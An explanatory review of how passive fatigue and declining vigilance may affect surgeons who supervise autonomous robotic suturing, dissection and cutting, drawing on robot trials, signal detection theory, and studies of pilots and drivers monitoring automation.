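# Passive fatigue in surgeons who supervise autonomous phases of an operation

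## What a supervising surgeon does, and the kinds of fatigue involved

Surgeons steer most hospital surgical robots from a console, movement by movement. In research laboratories, robots have begun to stitch, clip and cut tissue by themselves while a surgeon watches and can stop the robot or take control. Engineers call this supervised autonomy. The surgeon spends minutes at a time monitoring instead of operating. Prolonged monitoring with little to do can cause a distinct kind of fatigue, called passive fatigue, which is a loss of engagement and alertness. Researchers have studied it mostly in drivers and very little in surgeons.

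A surgeon may finish the hard part of an operation and leave the robot to close the wound. One gripper pushes a curved needle through the tissue, the other draws it out and pulls the thread tight, and the two then pass the needle between them and line it up for the next stitch. The surgeon's hands are off the controls. In *STITCH 2.0*, Hari, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured about 100 seconds per stitch on a practice pad, or ten minutes for a row of six. The needle stays still for nearly two thirds of that time while the software estimates its position. If the thread catches on a gripper, the surgeon has to notice, stop the robot and free the thread before the next stitch goes wrong.

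Do those ten minutes rest the surgeon, or leave the surgeon less ready when the thread catches? How long can one person keep watching like this?

The people who build such robots mostly expect them to give surgeons some rest. In Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025), Axel Krieger, a roboticist at Johns Hopkins University, said that a surgeon who is tired late in the day could hand over portions of the operation, "just watch the robot do it", and intervene if necessary. Nagy and Haidegger (2022), in *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, likewise expect that automating monotonous subtasks may reduce fatigue and mental load and free the surgeon for the critical steps. Both predictions are about the effort that the robot saves and leave out the effort of watching it.

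### Supervised autonomy on the 0 to 5 scale

The usual measure of a surgical robot's autonomy is a scale from 0 to 5, similar to the levels of automation for cars, which Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues set out in *Science Robotics* in 2017. At level 0 the surgeon commands every movement, even when a robot arm makes it. At level 1 the robot assists, for example by keeping an instrument inside a boundary, while the surgeon keeps continuous control. At level 2 the robot carries out a specific task that the surgeon has chosen and started, such as a row of stitches. At level 3 the robot also draws up the plan, and the surgeon selects or approves it. A level 4 robot makes medical decisions under a doctor's oversight, and a level 5 robot needs no human at all.

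Supervised autonomy here covers levels 2 and 3, although Nagy and Haidegger use the term for level 3 alone. According to them, the surgeon must recognise and deal with adverse events at level 2, but from level 3 upwards the system must recognise them and either resolve them or send the surgeon a request to take over.

Real systems do not fit neatly into these levels. *STITCH* (Hari, Kim and colleagues, 2024) places its suturing robot at level 2, yet in one set-up the robot could call for help up to twice per row of stitches. A newer robot that removes kidney tumours plans its own cuts for a person to approve, which looks like level 3, and its most serious error produces no signal. The level is therefore a rough guide to fatigue. It matters more how long the surgeon watches between actions and whether a failure triggers an alarm.

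In 2024, Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, and Gary Guthart of Intuitive Surgical, which makes the widely used da Vinci robot, proposed another term, "augmented dexterity", for a robot performing a subtask under the close supervision of a surgeon who is "ready to take over at a moment's notice". This is a stricter standard than Krieger's description of a tired surgeon who watches. The surgeon can rest only to the extent that they remain ready to take over, and the definition does not cover how to stay ready through ten uneventful minutes.

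### What there is to watch

Of the autonomous tasks, suturing has the longest record. Krieger's earlier robot, the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), stitched bowel in a live pig by keyhole surgery in 2022. It needed specially marked tissue and followed a predetermined plan, according to Medical Device Developments. STITCH and STITCH 2.0, both from Goldberg's laboratory, run on a research version of the da Vinci and don't need markers, but so far they have sutured only a straight, raised wound on a soft training pad.

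In 2025 Krieger's group moved from a single task to a whole step of an operation, when a robot did the clipping and cutting part of gallbladder removal on eight pig gallbladders outside the body (*SRT-H*; Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025). *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists the 17 tasks involved. The robot grasps the neck of the gallbladder, places three clips on one tube and cuts it, then does the same with the other tube. The tool returns to its starting position after every clip and cut.

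Two groups have tested robots on live animals since STAR. The Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) reported in 2025 that its robot, guided by the endoscope image alone, had held back tissue, picked up gauze and clipped a blood vessel. The university's account does not include how long each manoeuvre took or how often a person stepped in. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) describe a robot that removed the appendix from live rabbits, including making the cut with an electrically heated instrument.

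Other recent robots cut or cauterize tissue. In *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy*, Kilmer, Henrich and colleagues (2026) built the kidney robot mentioned above and tested it on hydrogel models cast from patients' scans. In *ProCut* (2026), a person drew the line of dissection on the camera image and stretched the tissue by remote control, and the robot then cut chicken skin along that line. In *Supervised Autonomous Bimanual Suction and Cauterization for Bleeding Control*, Fan, Eagleson and colleagues (2026) used a two-armed robot to seal bleeding injuries on spleens outside the body. The robot covered an average of 82.9% of the bleeding surface across seven injuries, so a supervisor would still have had to judge the rest.

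| System | Setting | Length of the autonomous phase | Failures and interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| STITCH, Hari and colleagues | Training pad, rows of six stitches | About 2 min 40 s per stitch | 2.93 stitches before failure; 2.25 before a call for help |
| STITCH 2.0, Hari and colleagues | Training pad, rows of six stitches | About 1 min 40 s per stitch | 4.87 stitches unaided; all six with up to two corrections |
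| SRT-H, Kim and colleagues | Eight pig gallbladders outside the body | Minutes, with pauses | No human intervention |
| Kidney robot, Kilmer and colleagues | Eight hydrogel kidneys | About 12 min | No emergency halts |
| Appendix robot, Yee and colleagues | Four live rabbits | 15 to 34 s | Three completed; one stopped at the start |

These trials measured the robots and recorded only how often the person supervising intervened. The results therefore describe the job of supervising but don't directly measure how tired the supervisor became.

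The autonomous phases are short. Twelve minutes is brief compared with the sessions of half an hour or more that are common in laboratory research on monitoring, and the half-minute phase with a rabbit is too short to cause boredom. But the phases are long for the amount of work done. Hari and colleagues estimate that a surgeon places a stitch in 5 to 10 seconds, so the supervisor of STITCH 2.0 watches for ten minutes while the robot does sewing that would take a surgeon a minute at most. The slowness is partly a limit of the technology, since the needle-tracking software produces only one estimate a second, and partly deliberate. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that SRT-H was nearly 41% slower than one expert surgeon, and Krieger told Science Friday that the team ran the robot slowly so that a person could intervene. Running the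 robot slowly also gives the supervisor more time with nothing to do.

The watching is not always continuous. The Robot Report describes the gallbladder phase as "a minutes-long string of 17 tasks", but the robot paused for people to load clips or change tools. In the rabbit operations, the surgeon pressed a key to tell the robot which stage it had reached, because the software's identification of the stage matched the surgeon's only 24.6% of the time. The kidney robot displayed every cutting plan and waited for approval before moving its arm. These chores may protect the surgeon from passive fatigue, though the designers included them for other reasons, and better software will remove some of them.

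How often the surgeon has to act varies widely. Without help, STITCH 2.0 ended 11 of its 15 rows in an error: a misaligned needle, a tangled thread or a failed insertion. With one correction allowed per row, five rows were still unfinished, and with two, all were completed. The surgeon therefore made 16 corrections in 90 stitches, or about one every nine or ten minutes. The original STITCH needed help about every five minutes, while SRT-H needed no correction from a surgeon in eight gallbladders. As the robots improve, the supervisor's job shifts from making frequent small corrections to waiting for something that hardly ever happens, which vigilance researchers have found hardest on human attention.

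A robot that corrects itself complicates supervision, because the surgeon sees real mistakes, most of which need no action, and has to recognise the one that does. SRT-H corrected itself about six times per procedure, according to ZME Science. The project page for *SRT-H* (2025) shows the clip applier closing in on both tubes instead of one, or overshooting and missing, before the software redirects it. STITCH retried a failed grasp up to five times before stopping. A surgeon who has watched a robot correct six errors has some reason to wait when it makes a seventh. Waiting could well be a mistake when the anatomy is unusual. Hansen and colleagues left out about a tenth of the tissues when they collected the robot's training data, because the artery branched or crossed the duct.

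How a failure is discovered matters as much as how often failures occur. A flagged failure is one that the machine detects and reports, as when STITCH signaled for help. In the fourth rabbit, a safety limit on the arm's joints stopped the robot before it touched tissue, and the surgeon finished the operation by hand. A silent failure is one that the machine does not report, so the supervisor must notice it. The STITCH 2.0 trials relied on a human supervisor to decide when a row looked beyond recovery.

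A supervising surgeon can at least see a tangled thread, but Kilmer and colleagues point out that a cut into a tumour often goes undetected until the pathology results arrive, hours or days later. They also tested a cruder version of their robot, which scanned the kidney only once, at the start. A person supervised those four trials too. In three of them the tool punctured the tumour, and the fourth ended early because a tool came unacceptably close. The trials did not test the supervisor, who may have had good reason to let the robot run, but it is hard to see how a more alert observer could have reacted to a boundary hidden beneath the surface.

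The supervisor may have very little time to act on a visible danger. The kidney robot cuts at 2 millimetres a second and aims to leave a 6-millimetre margin of healthy tissue around the tumour, which its designers reckon gives the supervisor about three seconds. The arm begins a controlled stop within 8 thousandths of a second of receiving the command, so the supervisor has nearly all of that time to notice the problem, decide and reach the control. A robot that cut twice as fast would shorten the time spent watching but halve the time to react. Kilmer and colleagues seem aware of how short this time is, since they describe approving the plan beforehand, rather than the emergency stop, as the main protection against an unintended cut.

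### Machines that already cut patients under supervision

Automatic cutting on patients predates all of these systems. Kilmer and colleagues date autonomous surgery to 1991, with PROBOT, a robot for removing prostate tissue. Automation has since advanced furthest in bone surgery, laser eye surgery and radiotherapy, where the anatomy stays still or a plan made in advance remains valid. Hari and colleagues also list hair restoration as an approved use.

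Bone milling most closely resembles the scene with the stitches. Robots such as ROBODOC, which surgeons first used for hip replacements in the 1990s, cut a cavity in the bone according to a plan based on a CT scan. The surgeon fixes the bone to the robot, starts the cutter and stands by with a hand-held control that has a stop button. The milling can last more than ten minutes. If the bone shifts, a sensor halts the cutter, which flags that failure to the surgeon.

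In waterjet resection of the prostate with the AquaBeam system, the surgeon marks the tissue to be removed on an ultrasound image. A jet of salt water then follows the marked outline while the surgeon watches the live image. The surgeon controls the jet with a foot pedal and can stop it at any point. In the WATER trial, a randomised comparison published in 2018, the resection itself took about four minutes on average, compared with 27 with the conventional instrument.

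The waterjet cuts soft tissue in the prostate automatically in patients, but it follows an outline that the surgeon has just drawn. Robots that suture or dissect soft tissue by themselves, adjusting as it moves and changes shape, remain preclinical in late 2026. Their trials have used training pads, hydrogel models, animal organs and a few live animals. Nordqvist (2026), in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*, reports that in hospitals surgeons still control the operation. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, a review from January 2026, notes that most commercial systems still count as level 0. Krieger expects small functions such as suction or holding tissue to arrive first, and points to a camera that follows the surgery by itself, which US regulators have already approved.

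Surgeons who stand beside a milling robot or a waterjet are the closest thing to a clinical population of supervisors, but they watch the machine carry out a fixed plan in one stretch. Nobody yet spends a working day supervising robots that stitch and dissect, so evidence about fatigue in that work has to come from simulators, animal experiments and other occupations in which people watch machines.

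### Fatigue, attention and takeover

The terms for supervising surgeons' fatigue come mostly from research on drivers and operators of other automated equipment. Active fatigue is tiredness and strain from prolonged high workload, such as three hours of difficult dissection. Passive fatigue develops when there is much to monitor and little to do. Sleep-related fatigue comes from too little sleep, too many hours awake, or working when the body is set for sleep, regardless of the task.

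One surgeon can have all of these kinds of fatigue at once, after a night on call and a long morning at the console, and the remedies conflict. Taking work away relieves active fatigue, but experiments with drivers have shown that it can bring on passive fatigue, and it doesn't replace lost sleep. Krieger's surgeon at the end of the day probably has active fatigue, perhaps with some sleep loss, and a spell of watching may well relieve the hands and the concentration. But it may not improve alertness, and a surgeon who feels better for the break could still be slower to notice a loose thread.

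Underload means task demand so low that performance suffers. It describes the task rather than the state of the person doing it, as passive fatigue does, so a phase can be underloading from its first minute, before anyone has had time to tire. The vigilance decrement is the fall in detection of rare signals, or the slowing of responses to them, as time on task grows. Time on task is how long a person has been doing the same thing without a break. Researchers observe the decrement in performance and need not ask how the person feels.

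Situation awareness is knowing what is present, what it means and what is likely to happen next, three levels that Nagy and Haidegger call perception, comprehension and projection. During suturing, for example, a surgeon may see the thread, understand that it lies behind the needle, and foresee that it will tangle when the gripper pulls the needle out. Only a surgeon who foresees the tangle can act before it forms. A surgeon who is watching the screen but thinking about something else may get no further than seeing the thread.

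In a takeover, control passes from the machine to the person, either because the machine signals for it or on the person's own initiative. Takeover time is how long the person takes to resume control, and takeover quality is how well the person then performs. A quick takeover can still be poor if the surgeon takes the controls before working out where the needle is. The amount of work that follows a takeover varies widely. In STITCH, the supervisor made a single recovery movement and immediately handed control back, while the surgeon with the fourth rabbit had to complete an entire appendectomy.

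Readiness is the supervising surgeon's ability, at a given moment, to notice a failure and take over competently and in time. A flagged failure mainly tests the ability to take over, because an alarm has already alerted the surgeon. With a silent failure, the surgeon must also notice the problem first, possibly after seeing nothing go wrong all morning.

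## How detection of rare failures declines with time on watch

Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied how well people notice a rare fault after a long uneventful period. They have tested military personnel, students, drivers and pilots, but not surgeons supervising a robot, so the findings apply to surgeons only by analogy.

Research on this decline began during the Second World War, when the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why radar operators missed signals late in a watch. Mackworth built a two-hour test in which a pointer moved round a blank dial in small steps, one each second. The pointer took a double step twelve times in each half-hour, at irregular moments, and the participant had to press a key each time. In the results Mackworth published in 1948, participants caught about 84% of the double steps in the first half-hour, 74% in the second,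 73% in the third and 72% in the last.

Most of the loss therefore came early. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, also concluded that the loss for a simple visual signal is small and essentially complete after about 35 minutes. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, describe a task in which detection starts to fall within three minutes. Pictures follow one another on a screen, and the watcher responds only when one stays up slightly longer than the rest. Detection could therefore decline even during a ten-minute row of stitches.

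Mackworth also looked for ways to prevent the decline in detection. In a short history of the subject, Noyes lists shorter working periods, breaks, feedback and, for a while, amphetamines. A telephone call in the middle of the session also helped, but urging people to pay attention did not.

### What makes the decline steeper or shallower

Researchers count anything the watcher has to judge as an event, whether normal or faulty, and the rate of events matters a good deal. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of this research, describes a 1979 experiment in which Raja Parasuraman played sounds to volunteers for 45 minutes, at 15 or 30 a minute. Some listened for a tone hidden in a burst of noise. Others heard a repeated tone and listened for a slightly louder one, so they had to remember the usual loudness. Every group detected fewer targets as time passed,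 but only the group with both the fast rate and the memory load became worse at telling targets from ordinary sounds.

In 1995 Judi See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found this loss of discrimination in many more kinds of task. The average loss between the start and end of a watch was 0.73 on a standardised scale, a moderate effect, though some conditions showed none. The rate of events mattered most when people compared a physical feature, such as brightness, with a remembered standard. In those tasks, the predicted loss rose from near zero at the slowest rates, around five events a minute, to about 1.0 at sixty. The decline was steeper when signals were faint or otherwise difficult. Other experiments have shown that watching is also harder when people are unsure when or where a signal will appear.

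By these measures, a suturing robot is undemanding to watch. STITCH 2.0 finishes stitches at a rate well below the slowest in the pooled studies. The surgeon compares each stitch with a remembered standard, but years of sewing have made that standard familiar. If the surgeon had to judge only finished stitches, the research would predict little loss in the ability to recognise a bad one, although it would still predict that the surgeon would miss some for a different reason.

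### Failing to see a fault and hesitating to act on it

A surgeon's detection rate may fall because the surgeon can no longer tell a misplaced stitch from a sound one, or because the surgeon sees the difference but hesitates to stop the robot. The detection rate alone cannot separate these possibilities, so psychologists use signal detection theory, which considers false alarms (stopping the robot for a sound stitch) as well as hits (stopping it for a misplaced one).

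Suppose that every stitch gives the surgeon some evidence that it is misplaced, such as an odd angle or a loose loop. Sound stitches usually give little evidence and misplaced ones more, but the two groups overlap. The theory in its simplest form treats each group as a bell curve of the same width. The surgeon stops the robot whenever the evidence passes a certain threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the distance of the threshold above the point midway between the averages, so a surgeon with a higher c demands more evidence before acting. If H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve, then

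d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

In an invented example, a surgeon early in a watch catches 90% of misplaced stitches and stops the robot for 5% of sound ones. Since 90% of misplaced stitches exceed the surgeon's threshold for stopping, the threshold lies 1.282 standard deviations below their average. Only 5% of sound stitches exceed it, so it lies 1.645 above theirs. The distance between the two averages, d′, is therefore 2.927. The midpoint between them lies 1.463 above the average for sound stitches, and the threshold's distance above that midpoint, c, is 0.18. Later the surgeon catches only 75% of misplaced stitches but also stops for only 2% of sound ones, and the same arithmetic gives the right-hand column.

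| | Early in the watch | Late in the watch |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 90% | 75% |
| False alarms | 5% | 2% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 2.93 | 2.73 |
| Criterion, c | 0.18 | 0.69 |

Most of the lost detections come from a greater reluctance to respond, as the criterion has risen substantially while sensitivity has barely changed. The change in criterion alone would have reduced hits to 78%, whereas the change in sensitivity alone would have left them at 88%.

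This conclusion depends on a small change in the false alarm rate. If that rate had stayed at 5%, the same fall in hits would have lowered d′ to 2.32, a loss three times as large. Nobody could measure such a small change over a row of six stitches, and even long laboratory sessions often produce too few false alarms to measure it well.

Reduced sensitivity and a raised criterion would call for different remedies. A misplaced stitch looks fine to a surgeon whose sensitivity has dropped, so a clearer image might help, but a reminder to speak up would not. A surgeon whose criterion has risen notices that the needle went in at a slightly odd angle but lets the robot continue, and may be more inclined to do so if the robot often corrects itself, as SRT-H does. Making it quick and harmless to pause the robot might lower the criterion again.

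Psychologists have argued for sixty years over whether a fall in sensitivity or a rise in the criterion is more common. In 1963 Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory attributed the change over a watch to the criterion, while Jane Mackworth and Martin Taylor, using a different clock task, found a fall in sensitivity. The studies pooled in 1995 seemed to favour sensitivity. In 2016 David Thomson, Derek Besner and Daniel Smilek pointed out that if people make almost no false alarms at the start, the rate cannot fall any further, and a rising criterion then looks like lost sensitivity. They asked people to pick out words for four-legged animals and, for some participants, included names of other creatures that were likely to cause false alarms. When they used responses to those names to measure false alarms, only the criterion had changed. Fraulini et al. (2017), in *A critical examination of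 research theoretical underpinnings*, objected to the methods and the reasoning. Klein and Feltmate agree that Thomson and colleagues left out much of the older evidence, but accept that a measured fall in sensitivity can be an artefact.

A surgeon may also be thinking about the next patient and take in nothing for a few seconds. During such a lapse, the surgeon would miss even a glaring fault, largely regardless of criterion or sensitivity. In *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, McCarley and Yamani (2021) separated lapses from changes in criterion and sensitivity by varying the strength of the signal and plotting how often people reported it at each strength. Greater reluctance to report a signal shifts the whole curve towards stronger signals, and lower sensitivity flattens it. Lapses lower the top of the curve, where the signal is too obvious for an attentive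 person to miss. Among 99 young adults, all three changes appeared between the first and last blocks of the task.

Later studies have confirmed the lapses and the rising criterion more firmly than the loss of sensitivity. *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate* (Román-Caballero and colleagues, 2022) applied the same analysis to 553 people who had done a different task, and found evidence for lapses instead of a loss of sensitivity. *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again* (Inman, Sato and colleagues, 2023), a preregistered replication, also attributed most of the decline to a rising criterion and lapses. *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement* (Skinner, Cook and colleagues, 2026) required an answer to every picture, so that a failure to answer would not be counted as a "no". Over blocks of about five minutes,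 the criterion rose and sensitivity showed no reliable change. People also failed to answer more often, but this did not explain the rise in the criterion. The most likely danger for a supervising surgeon is therefore a growing reluctance to intervene, along with moments of inattention, while the ability to recognise a bad stitch stays mostly intact.

### The rarer the failure, the more often people miss it

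The criterion may rise partly because people learn how seldom they need to act. In 1978 Angus Craig reanalysed 30 published studies and found that watchers tend to begin by reporting more signals than there are, then cut back until their reports roughly match the true number. Some of the apparent decline over a watch is therefore an adjustment to how often signals occur, but a person who reports less often still misses more of the real ones.

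Detection also falls when signals are rarer and the length of the watch stays the same. In 1969, Alan Baddeley and Peter Colquhoun showed people a row of six discs every two seconds and asked them to report any row in which one disc was slightly larger. The share of rows with a large disc ranged from 2% to 36%. When large discs were rarer, people caught a smaller proportion of them and raised fewer false alarms. Psychologists now call this the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues drew wide attention to it in 2005 with a simulated baggage search, in which people missed 7% of targets when half the bags contained one and 30% when one bag in a hundred did.

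Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. In 2013 Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe slipped a set of mammograms into the routine work of a screening clinic, where fewer than one case in a hundred is cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the set. When radiologists read the same set in a test where half the cases were cancers, they missed 12%.

Low prevalence and time on task are separate problems, although they often occur together. Rarity can lower detection from the first minute, before anyone has had time to tire. Frequent signals do not prevent detection from declining over time. In *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement*, 56 people watched for targets that made up 10%, 15% or 20% of the pictures, and detection still fell as the task continued.

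A supervisor who often has to help a surgical robot, as with the original STITCH, comes to expect trouble, but one whose robot fails once in a hundred operations would learn, correctly, that nearly every stitch is sound, and would be more likely to miss a bad one. The more reliable robot is still safer overall if its failure rate falls by a larger factor than the supervisor's miss rate rises, but a hospital would be wrong to assume that the supervisor catches the same share of failures as before.

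### Pilots and drivers who monitor automation

Pilots monitoring a flight are more like supervising surgeons than people watching a clock are, because pilots are experts watching a changing scene that matters to them. In *Vigilance impossible*, Casner and Schooler (2015) put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a full-motion simulator. As the monitoring pilot, each had to call out when the aircraft neared an assigned altitude. The pilots missed 35 of 142 callouts (25%), and only one pilot made all nine.

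The pilots' performance did not get worse with time. They did about equally well on the first, second and third callouts of each flight segment, which lasted 16.5 minutes on average. This is weak evidence against a decline, since each segment was short and provided only three measurements. Callouts are also routine events that a pilot can see coming, unlike a robot's failure.

The misses had other causes, namely competing tasks and mind-wandering. Pilots made 42% of the callouts that came due while they were talking or handling equipment, compared with 82% of the others. About every two minutes, the experimenter asked pilots what they were thinking about. Their thoughts were unrelated to the flight in 43% of cases when they were only monitoring, and in about 10% when they were busy with something else. In the part of the flight where one altitude followed directly on another, pilots whose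 minds had wandered made 68% of the callouts, compared with 91% for those who had stayed on task. In the part with natural pauses, pilots mostly daydreamed during the pauses, with no visible harm to their callouts.

Being assigned to monitor also seemed to matter. With the automation fully on, both pilots were in effect watching it, but the same people reported wandering thoughts 41% of the time as monitoring pilot and 21% as the pilot flying. A surgeon who thinks of the robot as the one operating may well let their mind wander in the same way. A fault is also easier to miss during chores such as loading clips, as it is during the pilots' other duties.

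*Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, 2018) reports that people watching for hazards during a 40-minute drive in a simulated automated car became steeply worse at detecting them, and slower to react, as the drive went on. Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019) describes a later study in which the same psychologists tested 60 more drivers, with an average age of about 20. The car steered itself along a straight road in fog, passing a stationary car every two or four seconds. Each stationary car was visible for a third of a second, and drivers had to press a button if it stuck out dangerously into the lane, as about one in nineteen did.

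Detection dropped mainly between the first and second ten-minute periods. From the first period to the last, it fell by 20% when cars came quickly and on an unpredictable side of the road, and by 6% when they came slowly and on alternate sides. False alarms also fell, so part of the decline came from drivers adopting a stricter criterion for judging a car dangerous. The practice drive may have contributed to this shift, because dangerous cars were nearly twice as common in it and drivers then had to adjust to seeing fewer.

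### Why attention fails

For a long time psychologists considered watching tedious but easy, and blamed the decline in detection on underload, meaning too little mental demand. Grier et al. (2003) describe how that view was challenged when people who had done these tasks rated them as hard mental work on a standard questionnaire. Joel Warm, Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews became leading advocates of the resource theory, which holds that sustained watching uses up mental capacity faster than a person can restore it.

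Results from the 60 drivers give this theory some support. The drivers rated the drive as demanding and frustrating, finished it more distressed than they began, and missed more hazards when there were more cars to inspect. If boredom had caused the misses, more cars should have reduced them. But the theory also predicts a steeper decline under heavier demands, and the difference in steepness between the conditions was not statistically reliable. The team also took the fall in the drivers' sensitivity, measured as A′, as a sign of depletion, but simulations reported by Klein and Feltmate show that A′ can fall when only the criterion has moved.

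In *A Resource-Control Account of Sustained Attention* (2015), Thomson, Besner and Smilek propose that people gradually lose control over their attention rather than running out of it, and that more of it goes to daydreaming, which uses the same capacity as the task. Martínez-Pérez et al. (2021) consider this the model that best brings the findings together. It can explain why people report high effort, since repeatedly returning attention to a dull task is tiring, and it fits the growing number of lapses.

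Neither account fully explains the pilots' daydreaming, which was at least as common at the beginning of the flight as later. Casner and Schooler suggest that experienced monitors already know how rarely they will need to act, so their attention drifts from the start. If so, a surgeon supervising a fiftieth robotic closure might be inattentive from the first stitch, and a study that measured only decline over time would miss the problem.

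The theories call for different remedies, either giving an overloaded watcher less to inspect or giving an underloaded one more to do. Klein and Feltmate expect that no single theory will explain the decline, since several causes probably operate at once and to different degrees in different jobs. The evidence on rising criteria and lapses seems to favour loss of control as the explanation for a task as slow as watching a robot sew, though nobody has tested either theory on that task.

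### Would a surgeon watching real tissue escape the decline?

Hancock (2013), in *In search of vigilance*, argues that laboratory experiments partly cause the decline in detection. In his account, experimenters make participants watch a badly designed display that the participants have no reason of their own to watch, so they sensibly pay less attention. Hancock holds the task's designer responsible and says that good design should remove the need for such watching.

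Some evidence suggests that detection doesn't decline in realistic scenes. When James Szalma and colleagues moved observers through a realistic three-dimensional scene in 2014, detection held steady. Greenlee and colleagues replied that their drivers had also moved through a realistic scene, and their detection had still declined. That reply isn't very strong, because watching an identical grey car appear every few seconds on a straight foggy road is nearly the same task as Mackworth's clock, even if it looks different, and most of the drivers were students earning course credit.

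The best evidence from medical experts also supports Hancock. A 2024 study by Sian Taylor-Phillips and colleagues covered 360 specialists who had read mammograms from more than a million women in ordinary practice. As a session went on, the readers worked faster and raised fewer false alarms, with no significant change in the share of cancers they caught. However, mammogram readers set their own pace and must give a decision on every case, while a surgeon watching a robot does neither and can go ten minutes without stating a decision.

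Hancock explains the decline as a reasonable response to being forced to watch. Surgeons who supervise autonomous phases also have to watch, so they may show the same decline. They have better reasons to care than students do, but the pilots were professionals too and still missed a quarter of their callouts.

How much the surgical image protects the surgeon probably depends on how long the fault stays visible. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline for signals that stay in view. A misplaced stitch stays where it is, so a surgeon whose attention slipped for half a minute can still catch it, though the next stitches will make it harder to undo. A thread looping over a gripper is visible only briefly before the robot pulls it tight. With the kidney robot, the supervisor has three seconds to react, and a single lapse could use up all of that time.

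## How low workload produces passive fatigue

A watcher with passive fatigue may lose interest and energy some time before missing anything. Paula Desmond and Peter Hancock distinguished passive from active fatigue in 2001. Most of the evidence since then comes from students in driving simulators, with some from people overseeing simulated drones. Nobody has measured passive fatigue in surgeons supervising a robot.

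Desmond and Hancock distinguished active from passive fatigue by how often a person has to act. Their example of frequent action is a motorway driver, who changes speed a thousand or more times an hour. Passive fatigue comes from "system monitoring with either rare or even no overt perceptual-motor requirements", which fairly describes the work of a surgeon supervising a robot as it sutures.

### From having little to do to responding slowly

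A driver in a gusty crosswind has to keep correcting the steering, and each gust reminds the driver of the task. The driver tries harder to stay in lane and becomes tense. The psychologist Robert Hockey calls this way of coping "strain", in which people keep up their performance but with more effort and distress. Engagement, which psychologists measure as energy, interest and concentration, falls only a little, and the driver still reacts quickly.

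When the car drives itself, the driver gets no external reminders to pay attention. In Hockey's account, the goal of watching the road weakens unless the driver keeps renewing it, and renewing it is tiring. The task also seems to need very little effort, so the driver puts in less and settles for a lower standard of watching. Engagement and alertness fall, and the driver responds slowly when something happens.

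### The wind-gust and automation experiments

Saxby, Matthews and colleagues (2013) tested this sequence in two experiments in *Active and Passive Fatigue in Simulated Driving*. In the first, 108 students drove for 10, 30 or 50 minutes in one of three conditions, with 12 students in each combination of condition and duration. Some drove normally, and others drove through frequent gusts of wind, which were meant to cause active fatigue. For the passive group, the car controlled its own speed and steering. These drivers only had to press the turn signal if one of two red diamonds on the screen changed into an arrow to show that the automation had failed, which never happened.

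Drivers' engagement fell in every condition, but much more with automation than with wind. Drivers in the automated condition also rated their workload lowest, so reducing their work had not prevented fatigue. Distress rose most in the wind condition.

In the second experiment, 168 other students drove for 10 or 30 minutes under the same three conditions. They all then drove by hand for four minutes on a straight, flat road without wind. Two and a half minutes into that stretch, a parked van pulled out in front of them.

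| | Wind gusts | Normal driving | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated workload, first experiment | Highest | Middle | Lowest |
| Fall in engagement, first experiment (effect size, 0 to 1) | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.74 |
| Average time to brake for the van, second experiment | 1.16 s | 1.22 s | 1.38 s |

Drivers who had driven in wind took an average of 0.65 seconds to start steering away from the van, compared with 1.02 seconds for those who had been in the automated car. Most drivers hit the van. Those who had driven in wind avoided it most often, and none of the 28 who had spent half an hour in the automated car avoided it.

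Vehicle control did not suffer. Once they had settled back into steering, drivers whose cars had been automated wandered about 16% less within their lane than those who had driven in wind. Saxby and colleagues suspect that very steady steering can be a sign of limited attention. If the same holds in surgery, a surgeon could take over, place a neat stitch and still be slow to react to a sudden bleed.

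The braking delay was small, at 0.16 seconds compared with normal driving, in which time the kidney robot would cut another third of a millimetre. Normal driving is a fairer comparison than the wind group, which had just spent 10 or 30 minutes practising quick corrections. A surgeon who has to notice a subtle fault while still only watching could lose far more time. The drivers were reacting to a van pulling out, which is hard to miss, and they were tested some minutes after automation ended, with their hands already on the wheel.

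The evidence is weakest for the claim that people withdraw effort when workload is low. Drivers using automation reported concentrating on the task as much as those driving normally, and avoiding it no more, although they found the drive less challenging. Either they had not reduced their effort, or they had done so without noticing, which a questionnaire would not detect.

If a robot takes ten minutes to sew a row of stitches, it matters how soon the supervising surgeon's engagement falls. *Fatigue States are Multidimensional* (Saxby, Matthews and colleagues, 2007), an earlier paper on these experiments, describes a rapid drop in engagement within the first ten minutes of automation and a slower one afterwards. Confusion and distractibility also rose. The timing is uncertain because different people drove for each duration and the groups did not differ reliably in how early the fall came.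 In the second experiment, which had livelier scenery, engagement had fallen less than in the first after ten minutes, but about as much after thirty.

A later experiment from the same research programme, *Fatigue and Secondary Media Impacts in the Automated Vehicle* (2023), supports the finding on braking but not the one on crashes. Drivers spent 40 minutes with full automation, automated speed only, or no automation, and met the van two minutes after returning to manual control. Of the 60 drivers in each group, 13 never braked after full automation, 10 after partial automation and three after driving by hand throughout. Drivers who did brake after automation braked later than those who had driven by hand. About the same number of drivers crashed in each group. Automation reduced the drivers' physical effort, but they felt as tired as those who had driven by hand. How tired a surgeon feels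 may therefore be a poor guide to how quickly they would react.

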